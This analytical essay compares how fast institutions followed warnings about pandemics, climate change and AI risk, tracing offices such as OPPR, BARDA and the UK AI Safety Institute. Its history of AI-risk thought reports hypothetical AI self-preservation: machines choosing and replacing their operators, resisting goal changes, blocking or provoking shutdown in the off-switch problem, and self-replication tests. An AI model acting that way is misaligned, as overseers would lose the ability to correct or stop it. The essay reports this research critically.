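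In 1995 the WHO's member states asked it to revise the International Health Regulations, which descended from nineteenth-century sanitary conventions and by then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 1997 a bird flu virus, H5N1, infected 18 people in Hong Kong and killed six of them. The WHO published a plan for pandemic influenza in 1999 that advised every country to set up a national planning committee, but the advice was not binding and many governments ignored it.

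SARS, a new respiratory disease that began in China, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. Chinese officials concealed the early outbreak, which exposed the weakness of regulations that covered only three diseases. Governments adopted the revised regulations in May 2005. Countries must now report any event that might become an international health emergency to the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window fairly well, since the revision had been under way for eight years before SARS gave governments a strong reason to finish it.

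American preparedness grew out of two other scares. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, and H5N1 returned in Asia in 2003, killing about half of the people known to have caught it. By 2005 the press was warning that a pandemic might be due, and Senators Barack Obama and Richard Lugar had published an article on the subject. In December 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which created an Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA).

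BARDA exists because a company has little reason to finish developing a vaccine or drug for a disease that may never spread. The government may be the only buyer, and the late stages of testing are the most expensive. BARDA pays for those stages and helps build manufacturing capacity. It was 13 years old when COVID-19 arrived, and it helped pay for several American vaccines, including Moderna's.

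Congress founded BARDA partly in response to the threat of a human H5N1 pandemic, which has not occurred, and BARDA continued to operate after the scare ended. The CDC had also created its swine flu unit in 1976 in response to a danger that did not materialise.

### The White House office

An assistant secretary at the health department cannot easily give orders to the Pentagon or the State Department. After Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, President Obama's National Security Council (NSC) therefore set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence. In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, merged it with the directorates for arms control and weapons of mass destruction, and the global health directorate's head left.

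Beth Cameron, who had led the directorate, argued in 2020 that closing it had slowed the government's response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied that his office had kept the expertise and worked more efficiently. Both were defending their own offices, and there is no good way to know how the government would have performed if the original directorate had stayed open.

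President Biden restored a separate directorate in 2021, but a later president could merge it again as easily as Bolton had. Congress tried to make the next office more durable by writing it into law. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022 created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), which opened in July 2023.

OPPR coordinated the federal response to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu, and mapped the government's spending on vaccines, drugs and tests for future outbreaks. This favourable description comes from Nikki Romanik, one of the office's former leaders, in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. The office was small, though counts of its staff differ. Romanik puts the number at more than 20, NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 in 2024, and Political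 Wire's *White House Pandemic Office Loses Half Its Staff* (2025) quotes a figure of 18 for January 2025.

More than half of the staff left as the Biden administration ended. Six remained when Trump returned to office, according to Romanik, and all six had left by the end of June 2025.

Some reports, including High Plains Journal's *Texas A&M veterinarian named head of Trump pandemic office*, named the biosecurity expert Gerald Parker as OPPR's new head. Romanik writes that this appointment never happened and that Parker instead ran the NSC's biosecurity directorate. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025) reports that his selection had relieved infectious disease experts. He resigned in July 2025, and the directorate was then empty as well. The White House had no senior official for pandemics, less than three years after Congress had required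 it to keep a pandemic office.

OPPR stayed empty for about a year. In May and June 2026, Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and *US adds $38 million for Ebola* (Aboulenein and Erman, 2026) reported a CDC warning that the outbreak could match or surpass the West African one. In early July the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, to lead OPPR, and returned one bioresponse specialist to the NSC. The White House told NOTUS that Brenner was on loan from HHS to help with "multiple ongoing outbreaks". A former official objected that nobody could run such an office "as an army of one". Later that month American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, requested records to find out which pandemic plans the government was using.

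KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as OPPR's director on 10 November 2026, with the post of global health security coordinator vacant. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reported that the administration made her acting head of the FDA on 30 November. OPPR still exists in law, but in early December it was unclear whether anyone was working there full-time.

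OPPR is empty, but the White House says that three of its policy councils handle pandemic preparedness together. There is some evidence that the work has suffered. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. Officials had not finished them more than a year later, and a former official told NOTUS that the people responsible kept leaving. OPPR's playbook for responding to outbreaks went to the NSC when the office emptied, and former officials do not know how closely the administration follows it.

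### Britain, the European Union and the Pandemic Agreement

Britain and the European Union (EU) also created new bodies after COVID-19 arrived. In 2020 Britain set up a Vaccine Taskforce to buy COVID-19 vaccines, and the taskforce later served as a model for AI bodies. The UK Health Security Agency opened in 2021 and took over the infectious disease work of Public Health England, which the government abolished. The EU already had a disease-control centre, which opened in 2005 after SARS. In 2020 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a European BARDA, and in September 2021 the Commission added the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) to secure vaccines, drugs and equipment.

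The British agency, HERA and BARDA also deal with other dangers, including chemical and radiological ones, so they fit the definition of a dedicated body only loosely. OPPR fits better, although it has had no staff for much of its short existence.

The international response to COVID-19 took longer. In December 2021 governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The United States had announced it was leaving the WHO and did not take part in the final talks. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it will bind only the countries that ratify it, and none can sign until governments finish an annex on sharing pathogens.

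The annex has to settle the terms of an exchange. Countries that detect a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Poorer countries have reason to insist on fair access, since rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

Governments had planned to adopt the annex in May 2026 but missed that date. In September one of the agreement's negotiators warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). According to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), delegates that month had still not agreed on basic matters, including what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a country must do when it finds one, and which laboratories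 and databases would take part.

Two more weeks of talks in Geneva ended on 13 November, and Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If governments meet it, only then will they have a text they can sign, more than five years after deciding to negotiate one.

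### Panic and neglect

Public health experts often describe this history as a cycle of "panic and neglect". An outbreak frightens governments into creating offices and spending money, but then memories fade and the money goes elsewhere. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank set up after the West African Ebola epidemic, used the phrase in a September 2019 report, a few months before COVID-19 appeared.

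The White House offices fit the general cycle of fear and forgetting well, including when one official returned to OPPR as Ebola cases rose. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* describes another sign of neglect, a retreat from both subjects at the research institute that had helped lead American work on them. But other bodies lasted, which the cycle does not easily explain.

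| Body | Started | Regular work between outbreaks | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO influenza network | 1952 | Tracks strains for seasonal vaccines | Still operating |
| BARDA | 2006 | Funds companies developing vaccines, drugs and tests | Had a director in November 2026 |
| NSC health security directorate | After Ebola, 2014–16 | Coordinates departments | Merged 2018, restored 2021, empty by mid-2025, one specialist back in 2026 |
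| OPPR | 2023 | Coordinates departments | Empty by mid-2025, one official from July 2026 |

The assistant secretary's office from 2006 also still exists, now as the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation's Health Preparedness* (2026) shows that it was recruiting outside experts for two advisory committees in October 2026.

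The bodies that lasted have work to do between pandemics. Influenza returns every winter, so vaccine makers would notice at once if the network stopped. BARDA has multiyear contracts with companies that want them to continue. A coordinating office close to the president has few outside clients, and its work is hard to see until an outbreak begins. The president can also empty it without asking Congress, even when the law requires it to exist.

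Fading memory also explains the timing in Washington poorly. The directorate lost its independence shortly after a new national security adviser arrived in 2018. OPPR lost its staff after a change of president in 2025, when COVID-19 was still a recent memory. New leaders who distrusted their predecessors' arrangements, or preferred their own, probably mattered at least as much as complacency. Four bodies are too few to prove this, and the two that lapsed were both in the White House, so it is hard to tell whether their location or the nature of their work made the difference.

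An agency's survival also doesn't mean that all its work continues. In August 2025 HHS announced that it was winding down 22 BARDA projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna had made against COVID-19. BARDA kept its name, legal powers and director, but lost much of its work on a technology that had produced vaccines within a year of a new virus appearing.

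## AI risk: from early warnings to the Taskforce and institutes of 2023

In April 2023, British ministers promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, modelled on the country's COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. Scientists had by then been describing the dangers of intelligent machines for more than seventy years. For most of that time, machines were far from posing those dangers, and no organisation was working on the problem.

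### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio, mostly argued that a computer could in principle imitate a brain. Near the end he considered why so many people disliked the idea. A machine that could think might think better than its makers, and even if they kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel humbled as a species. Pigs or rats might also supersede humans one day, he said, but nobody worried about that because it was millions of years away. The danger from machines would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it came at all. Turing called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and did not suggest doing anything about it.

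Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a fuller warning nine years later. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, which seemed to guarantee that people would stay in control. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using the record of its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had written it.

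The rest of Wiener's argument depends on speed. People can prevent a disaster only if they notice in time that a machine is going wrong, and a fast machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing. If nobody can intervene, the outcome depends on the original instructions. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible may bankrupt its owner with unsold stock. A machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games may win on points and destroy the country it was defending. Wiener therefore warned that people had "better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want.

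AI safety researchers now call this the alignment problem. Wiener advised only that scientists should use their imagination to work out where new techniques might lead.

In a 1965 paper, I.J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, gave a reason to expect sudden change. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

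People who repeat this passage often drop the proviso. They also tend to omit the paper's opening, which appears in Gizmodo's book extract *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we*. In 1965 Good was recommending the project, and he began by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998 he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

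Good was also the first of the three to ask for an organisation. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes a 1970 paper in which Good proposed an association to consider ultraintelligent machines. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He explained that cutting off the power might not work because the machine could recommend its own operators, arrange good pay for them, and choose older men who would not fear for their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots.

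Wiener's article is probably the best choice for the first isolated warning about AI. He thought the danger serious, explained how it would come about and published in *Science*, whereas Turing raised the subject in only a few sentences and Good was initially in favour of the technology. Muehlhauser's timeline goes back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler urged "war to the death" against machines in a satirical newspaper piece. Counting from Butler's piece would give a delay of 160 years, which few people would consider a fair measure of how slowly governments respond.

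### Thirty years without an organisation

The association that Good wanted was never founded, one reason being that nobody knew how to build the machine. Turing admitted in his talk that researchers had done very little work on programming a machine to think and had nothing yet "worth putting before a jury". Progress then disappointed many funders, and governments and companies cut their spending on AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s.

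Climate scientists in those years could measure the carbon dioxide in the air and calculate roughly how much warming a doubling would cause, but nobody could make similar measurements or calculations for an intelligence explosion. Burden et al. describe most of the thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative, and Turing said he had no very convincing arguments for his views on machine intelligence.

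The people who took the idea of superintelligent machines most seriously were often also looking forward to them. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, warned of human extinction in a 1993 paper for NASA. But he also argued that the advantages of such a machine were so great that people would stop at nothing to build one first (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). On that view, there was little a government could do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to let people overcome their biological limits, and eventually gave 2045 as the date. Much of the discussion in the 1990s took place on an email list for "extropians", who hoped that technology would transform the human body and mind.

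Few established scientists endorsed the early warnings about AI. In a 2003 book on threats to civilisation, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

The weakness of early AI cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the first organisation, the Singularity Institute, opened in 2000, twelve years before the breakthrough in deep learning, the technique behind today's systems. By 2000 the internet had allowed a few scattered enthusiasts to find one another, and some of them had money. This part of the history rests largely on insiders' accounts. Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled his timeline.

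### From the Singularity Institute to Puerto Rico

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher of 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. He wanted to build a safe advanced AI himself, which he called "Friendly AI", because he thought such a system could do enormous good. He and his colleagues later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and concentrated on making it safe, though Burden et al. cannot say exactly when. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes the same change of mission. Dating the start of organised warnings to 2000 would therefore mean counting an organisation that was then trying to build advanced AI.

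Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005, gave AI risk a place in a major university. AI was one of several threats to human survival that it studied. The institute closed in 2024, and Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, called his final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an epitaph.

Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded by the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn and Rees. Nine years earlier, Rees had found it hard to take people who predicted superintelligence seriously.

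These institutes wrote mainly for researchers. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, complains that people working on superintelligence had treated it as a technical challenge instead of a political one. Most of them were trying to match a machine's goals to its programmer's, without questioning the economic system in which companies would build it. Pueyo is an ecologist who favours shrinking the economy, so he had his own reasons for wanting a more political approach, but his description fits the period.

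Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience. Bostrom holds that intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction and planning, can accompany almost any goal, so a more intelligent machine will not necessarily have kinder aims. Even without malice, a machine with almost any goal has reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and resist having its goal changed, because all of these help it achieve that goal.

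His best-known example is a system told to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were powerful enough, it would turn the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory and stop anyone who tried to interfere. Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't solve the problem, because the machine could never be certain that it had counted correctly and might use the rest of the planet to keep checking.

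Critics have attacked several steps of this argument. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, objects that even if most possible intelligent machines would seek power, engineers do not choose designs at random. Similarly, most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, yet manufacturers build planes with all of them closed. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, expects gradual progress, because a powerful technology usually follows slightly worse versions. That might give people time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. Burden et al. think the case for concern remains plausible after these objections, but they are hardly neutral, since they published their history in a book that Rees co-edited.

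Bostrom's 2014 book made a serious argument but had no measurements to support it. Fisher and Severini, who are sceptical of how Bostrom reasons about the future, judge that it still "hugely influenced" elite opinion. Bill Gates and Elon Musk both praised it.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity that Tallinn had helped to found, brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI at a private meeting in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers, then signed an open letter asking for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". An attached list of research priorities covered unemployment, legal liability and autonomous weapons, as well as the control of very capable machines. The letter was milder than Bostrom's book, which probably helped it attract researchers who would not have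 signed a statement about human extinction.

The first technical agendas appeared at about the same time. MIRI published one at the end of 2014, and early in 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI and several co-authors showed that no simple choice of reward makes a machine leave its off switch alone. Suppose a machine expects to earn 10 points by carrying on with its task, and its designers have to decide how many points it gets if they shut it down. If they offer 5, it does better by preventing them from pressing the switch. If they offer 15, it does better by frightening them into pressing it. If they offer exactly 10, it can still do better by gambling. It might take a risk with an equal chance of 20 points or none, keep the 20 if it wins, and provoke a shutdown worth 10 if it loses, which averages 15.

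In 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with machines much closer to those in use. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of removing it. Work like this made it easier for ordinary computer scientists to take up the subject.

The organised warning about AI probably dates from 2014–15, when the book and the Puerto Rico letter won support from people outside a few small institutes. This date is debatable, because an organised warning is supposed to press governments to act and the signatories of 2015 were asking for research. In 2018 the Oxford and Cambridge institutes and several partners published a report on malicious uses of AI that urged policymakers to work with technical researchers on prevention. On a strict definition,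 the warning could therefore date from 2018, only five years before the Taskforce. On a looser one, it could date from 2005.

### Government AI offices before 2023

Governments already had units for AI by 2018. Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence, a joint unit of the business and culture ministries, oversaw a deal with industry to increase skills, investment and the use of AI by companies. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, also set up in Britain that year, studied problems such as biased algorithms and targeted advertising. In the United States, Congress created a temporary commission on AI and national security in 2018, largely out of concern about competition from China, and the White House opened an office to coordinate AI research in January 2021.

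None of these counts as a dedicated body for AI risk. They had staff and mandates, but to deal with AI as an industry, a field of research or a source of everyday unfairness, not the danger that Wiener and Bostrom described. The American climate office of 1978 does not count as a dedicated body for a similar reason. Biased algorithms can do real harm, and a definition of AI risk that included them would move the first British body back to 2018.

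Officials had heard the warning by October 2016, when a White House report on the future of AI considered superintelligence and concluded that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy. Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 went further. In it, ministers said they took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously, but they set up no unit to deal with it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

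The British government had little expertise in frontier AI even in early 2023. When the Taskforce's chair arrived in June, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was a frontier AI researcher. Nitarshan Rajkumar had three years' experience in the field and had interrupted his PhD in April to join the department.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

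*AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* places the AI risk movement's rise from niche to mainstream in the 2020s, after chatbots made AI popular. The main events took place within less than a year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 13 March 2023 | Britain announces a taskforce on foundation models in its Integrated Review Refresh, a foreign and security policy paper |
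| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause |
| 24 April | Britain promises the Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a statement on extinction risk |
| 18 June | Britain appoints Ian Hogarth to chair the Taskforce |
| 7 September | The Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
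| 26 October | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak says that Britain will set up an AI Safety Institute |
| 1 November | The United States announces its own institute |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park, and Britain launches its institute |

Ministers announced the Taskforce in March, one day before the release of GPT-4 and nine days before the letter calling for a pause, so neither can have given them the idea. ChatGPT could have, since it had been available for more than three months and ministers named it in April as an example of the technology they had in mind. Journalists nevertheless soon connected the Taskforce with the campaign for a pause. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce*, for example, mentioned the letter as background to the April funding.

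The letter's signatories, who included Musk and many AI researchers, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, but no government did. The charity behind the letter had also organised the Puerto Rico meeting eight years earlier, when it asked only for research.

The May statement, a single sentence, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but proposed no policy. The signatories included the heads of the leading AI companies and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warning when he proposed new international work on AI. Fisher and Severini point out that he treated it as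 the view of AI experts in general, though experts were deeply divided over whether AGI was coming at all.

Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and in early June he announced that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety. At the summit, in the first week of November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their new models, although nothing obliged them to.

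The new British institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and most of its people. The American institute had to start from nothing inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and had no director until February 2024.

### How the Taskforce's purpose changed

In April, ministers were thinking mainly about economic growth. In a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, they made the Taskforce responsible for "accelerating the UK’s capability" in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. It would spend the £100 million on computing infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capability, so that Britain could develop and use the technology without depending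 entirely on others. They expected better diagnoses, less paperwork for teachers and perhaps a tripling of productivity growth.

They also promised safety. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of AI systems, because businesses and the public would then trust the systems enough to adopt them. The release contains nothing about biological weapons, machines escaping control or human extinction.

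By June the emphasis had shifted towards safety. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit. The Taskforce would study the risks of AI and contribute to international "guardrails". AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. Ministers still wrote of seizing AI's extraordinary opportunities, so for a while the Taskforce had to pursue those as well as safety.

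Hogarth, a technology investor, had to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. He wrote the first progress report in September, and by then the Taskforce's work was almost entirely about safety. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) stated its mission as building a research team inside government "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Hogarth gave two examples of that risk: a system that is better at writing software could help people attack computer networks, and one that is better at modelling biology could help them make a pathogen more dangerous. He wanted someone other than the companies to do the testing, because otherwise they would be "marking their own homework".

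The Taskforce's advisory board included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and Britain's deputy national security adviser. Christiano, who had argued that AI progress would be gradual, was also a member. Hogarth also arranged to work with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In his first 11 weeks in the job, by his count, the researchers' combined experience of frontier AI grew from three years to more than fifty.

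The Taskforce of April 2023, the one people usually cite, therefore does not meet the definition of a dedicated body. It had its own money and a direct line to the prime minister, but its mandate was for a technology, and mostly for spreading its use. The renamed Taskforce of September easily meets the definition. In November the government formalised the separation by giving the safety work to the new institute and keeping in DSIT the work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capability.

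Ministers had used the word "safe" from the beginning, and the April release said that Britain should set the global standard for AI safety, so the later change was partly a matter of becoming more specific. But the Taskforce's work also changed, because buying AI for hospitals and schools is different from testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Testing also needs different staff, and almost none of the people who did it had arrived by April.

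The Taskforce's change of purpose hardly affects the length of the interval, because it moves the end date by less than five months. It matters more for explaining the speed. Ministers had already founded and funded the body for something else, so advocates of AI safety only had to persuade them to change its purpose. Something similar had happened with the American climate programme, which Congress created after cold winters and whose Policy Board later took up global warming. That change took eight years, compared with five months for the Taskforce.

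### The first wave and the network

Other governments followed quickly. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, within an agency that promotes information technology. Canada budgeted for one in April and launched it in November, the same month South Korea opened one inside a state research laboratory.

Some of the other institutes were older organisations with a new title. Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, founded in June 2022. The European Union gave it to the AI Office, which the European Commission had designed mainly to enforce the EU's new AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, lists Singapore's centre with its 2022 date alongside the British and American institutes. The list therefore makes it look as if the first AI safety institute opened six months before ChatGPT's release.

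IAPS avoids this problem by restricting the "first wave" to Britain, the United States and Japan, which had all built new institutes for advanced AI. Its deliberately broad description makes the three sound more alike than they were in practice. Britain's institute was testing models and publishing results while the other two were still recruiting.

The Centre for Future Generations compares how fast the institutes hired, counting from the day each body announced its senior leader. The British Taskforce took 81 days to publish its progress report, which listed the prominent researchers it had recruited. The American institute took 74 days to appoint Christiano as its head of AI safety. The EU's AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after more than 104 days. Counted from the first announcement of funding or of the institute itself, the British figure rises to 136 days and the American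 one to 167. The AI Office comes last on both counts, and the Centre thinks it may be the wrong kind of body for the job, because it must enforce a law while also encouraging innovation, and companies may be less open with an office that can fine them.

Some analysts quoted by IAPS also thought that the first wave of institutes focused too narrowly on dangerous capabilities and neglected bias or economic competitiveness. Others said that the institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies. The most obvious difficulty was the institutes' closeness to the companies, because they needed voluntary access to models and might hesitate to criticise the firms that provided it.

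At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their institutes. Australia, Germany and Italy signed, though they had not yet announced detailed plans for their own institutes. Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations found that each signatory could decide its institute's purpose. They also thought that rivalry had helped the idea spread, because every government wanted a say in how the world would govern AI.

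The United States chaired the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Kenya had joined by then, but Germany and Italy were not among the ten founding members. Of the ten, only Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and South Korea had a new national institute for the safety of advanced AI. For their first joint exercise, members tested one of Meta's models on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, and left tests related to weapons and cyberattacks for later.

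## The intervals side by side, with other hazards as a check

The usual comparison gives about nine years for AI, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 to the British AI bodies of 2023, and about ninety for climate change, from Arrhenius's calculation in 1896 to the IPCC in 1988. Both figures are correct, but the AI interval starts when a danger that people had already discussed for sixty years became a public cause, while the climate interval starts when one man published a calculation about the ice ages.

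### The same rule for each risk

The table gives each risk several start dates. It subtracts calendar years, so a figure can be off by up to a year.

| Risk | Kind of warning | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Isolated | Arrhenius, 1896 | IPCC, 1988 | 92 |
| Climate | Isolated | Callendar, 1938 | IPCC, 1988 | 50 |
| AI | Isolated | Turing, 1951 | British AI bodies, 2023 | 72 |
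| AI | Isolated | Wiener, 1960 | British AI bodies, 2023 | 63 |
| AI | Isolated | Good, 1965 | British AI bodies, 2023 | 58 |
| Climate | Organised | US presidential panel, 1965 | IPCC, 1988 | 23 |
| Climate | Organised | Charney report, 1979 | IPCC, 1988 | 9 |
| Climate | Organised | Villach, 1985 | IPCC, 1988 | 3 |
| AI | Organised | Singularity Institute, 2000 | British AI bodies, 2023 | 23 |
| AI | Organised | *Superintelligence*, 2014 | British AI bodies, 2023 | 9 |
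| AI | Organised | Report on malicious uses, 2018 | British AI bodies, 2023 | 5 |
| Pandemics | Organised | *Emerging Infections*, 1992 | BARDA, 2006 | 14 |
| Pandemics | Organised | *Emerging Infections*, 1992 | OPPR, 2023 | 31 |

Using the same table, counting AI from Turing's broadcast (72 years) and climate change from the 1985 Villach meeting (3 years) would make AI look slow, but that comparison would be as unfair as the popular one.

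Measured from organised warnings, the early dates give an interval of 23 years for each risk, while 1979 for climate change and 2014 for AI give 9 years for each. The nine-year intervals match to the month. Charney's group met in July 1979 and the IPCC in November 1988, while Bostrom's book came out in July 2014 and Britain launched its institute in November 2023. This is a coincidence, since other defensible dates give unequal intervals. The best single dates for the organised warnings are 1985 for climate change and 2014–15 for AI, which give 3 years for climate change and 8 or 9 for AI. Even if AI's organised warning began only in 2018, its interval is 5 years, still longer than climate change's 3.

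Counted from isolated warnings, the interval for AI is shorter than the one for climate change if the climate count starts with Arrhenius, and longer if it starts with Callendar. But part of the case for starting the AI count with Wiener is that he thought the danger serious, and neither Arrhenius nor Callendar was alarmed by warming. It is hard to find a climate scientist before the 1950s who meant a paper as a warning, so applying the same test to climate change would cut its interval to under forty years, compared with 63 for AI.

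Pandemics have no comparable isolated warning. AI's interval from 2014 is shorter than either pandemic interval in the table. But the WHO's influenza network started forty years before the 1992 report, so counting it as the first dedicated body makes the interval from that report negative.

AI therefore does not have the shortest interval on every reasonable pairing of warning and body.

### Different kinds of warning

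Equal intervals do not prove equal speed either, because the warnings of 1979 and 2014 had very different standing in government. The White House had requested the Charney report, while Bostrom, a philosopher, wrote his book without a government request. Taking nine years to act is therefore arguably slower in the case of the Charney report.

The interval is also shorter for AI than for climate change when measured from official documents. An American presidential panel discussed carbon dioxide in 1965, 23 years before the IPCC was founded. A White House report discussed superintelligence in 2016, 7 years before the first AI safety institutes were founded.

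Britain founded its institute before the first international scientific assessment of advanced AI existed. Britain commissioned that assessment at the Bletchley summit with the support of 28 countries and the European Union (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). An interim version appeared in May 2024. For climate change, the assessment came first and the international body followed nine years later.

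There was also less research to assess. In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* noted that there was relatively little scientific work on the risks of advanced AI, and that a recent IPCC assessment had drawn on 14,000 papers. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since the IPCC's founders had far fewer papers to draw on. But they did have Keeling's measurements and an agreed range for the warming. Governments did move faster on AI in this respect, because they founded bodies on less official evidence.

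### National units

The table still compares national AI bodies with an international climate panel. The closest climate equivalents of the AI safety institutes are national research units, and the American one is surprisingly old.

In March 1977 a workshop in Miami Beach concluded that the research effort on carbon dioxide was too small to give timely answers and that nobody was leading it in the United States or internationally. The new Department of Energy then opened an Office of Carbon Dioxide Effects Research and Assessment. According to the American Institute of Physics, the office's research programme ran only from 1978 to 1981, though a Carbon Dioxide Research Division later continued the work.

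The National Climate Program Office, also dating from 1978, covered climate in general, so it does not meet the strict definition of a dedicated body. The Energy Department's office does, because it had its own programme for one named problem. It opened 13 years after the presidential panel's report, but one year before the Charney report and seven years before Villach. Using the best date for the organised warning, the American climate unit came before the warning. The American AI institute came nine years after *Superintelligence*.

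The Energy Department funded research on a slow change in the atmosphere, while an AI safety institute tests products that companies may be about to release. Still, two units that each study a danger are easier to compare with each other than with an intergovernmental panel.

Britain was slower on climate. The Hadley Centre, the Met Office's climate research unit, opened in May 1990, 11 years after the Charney report and 5 years after Villach. Britain's interval for AI, nine years, falls between those two intervals.

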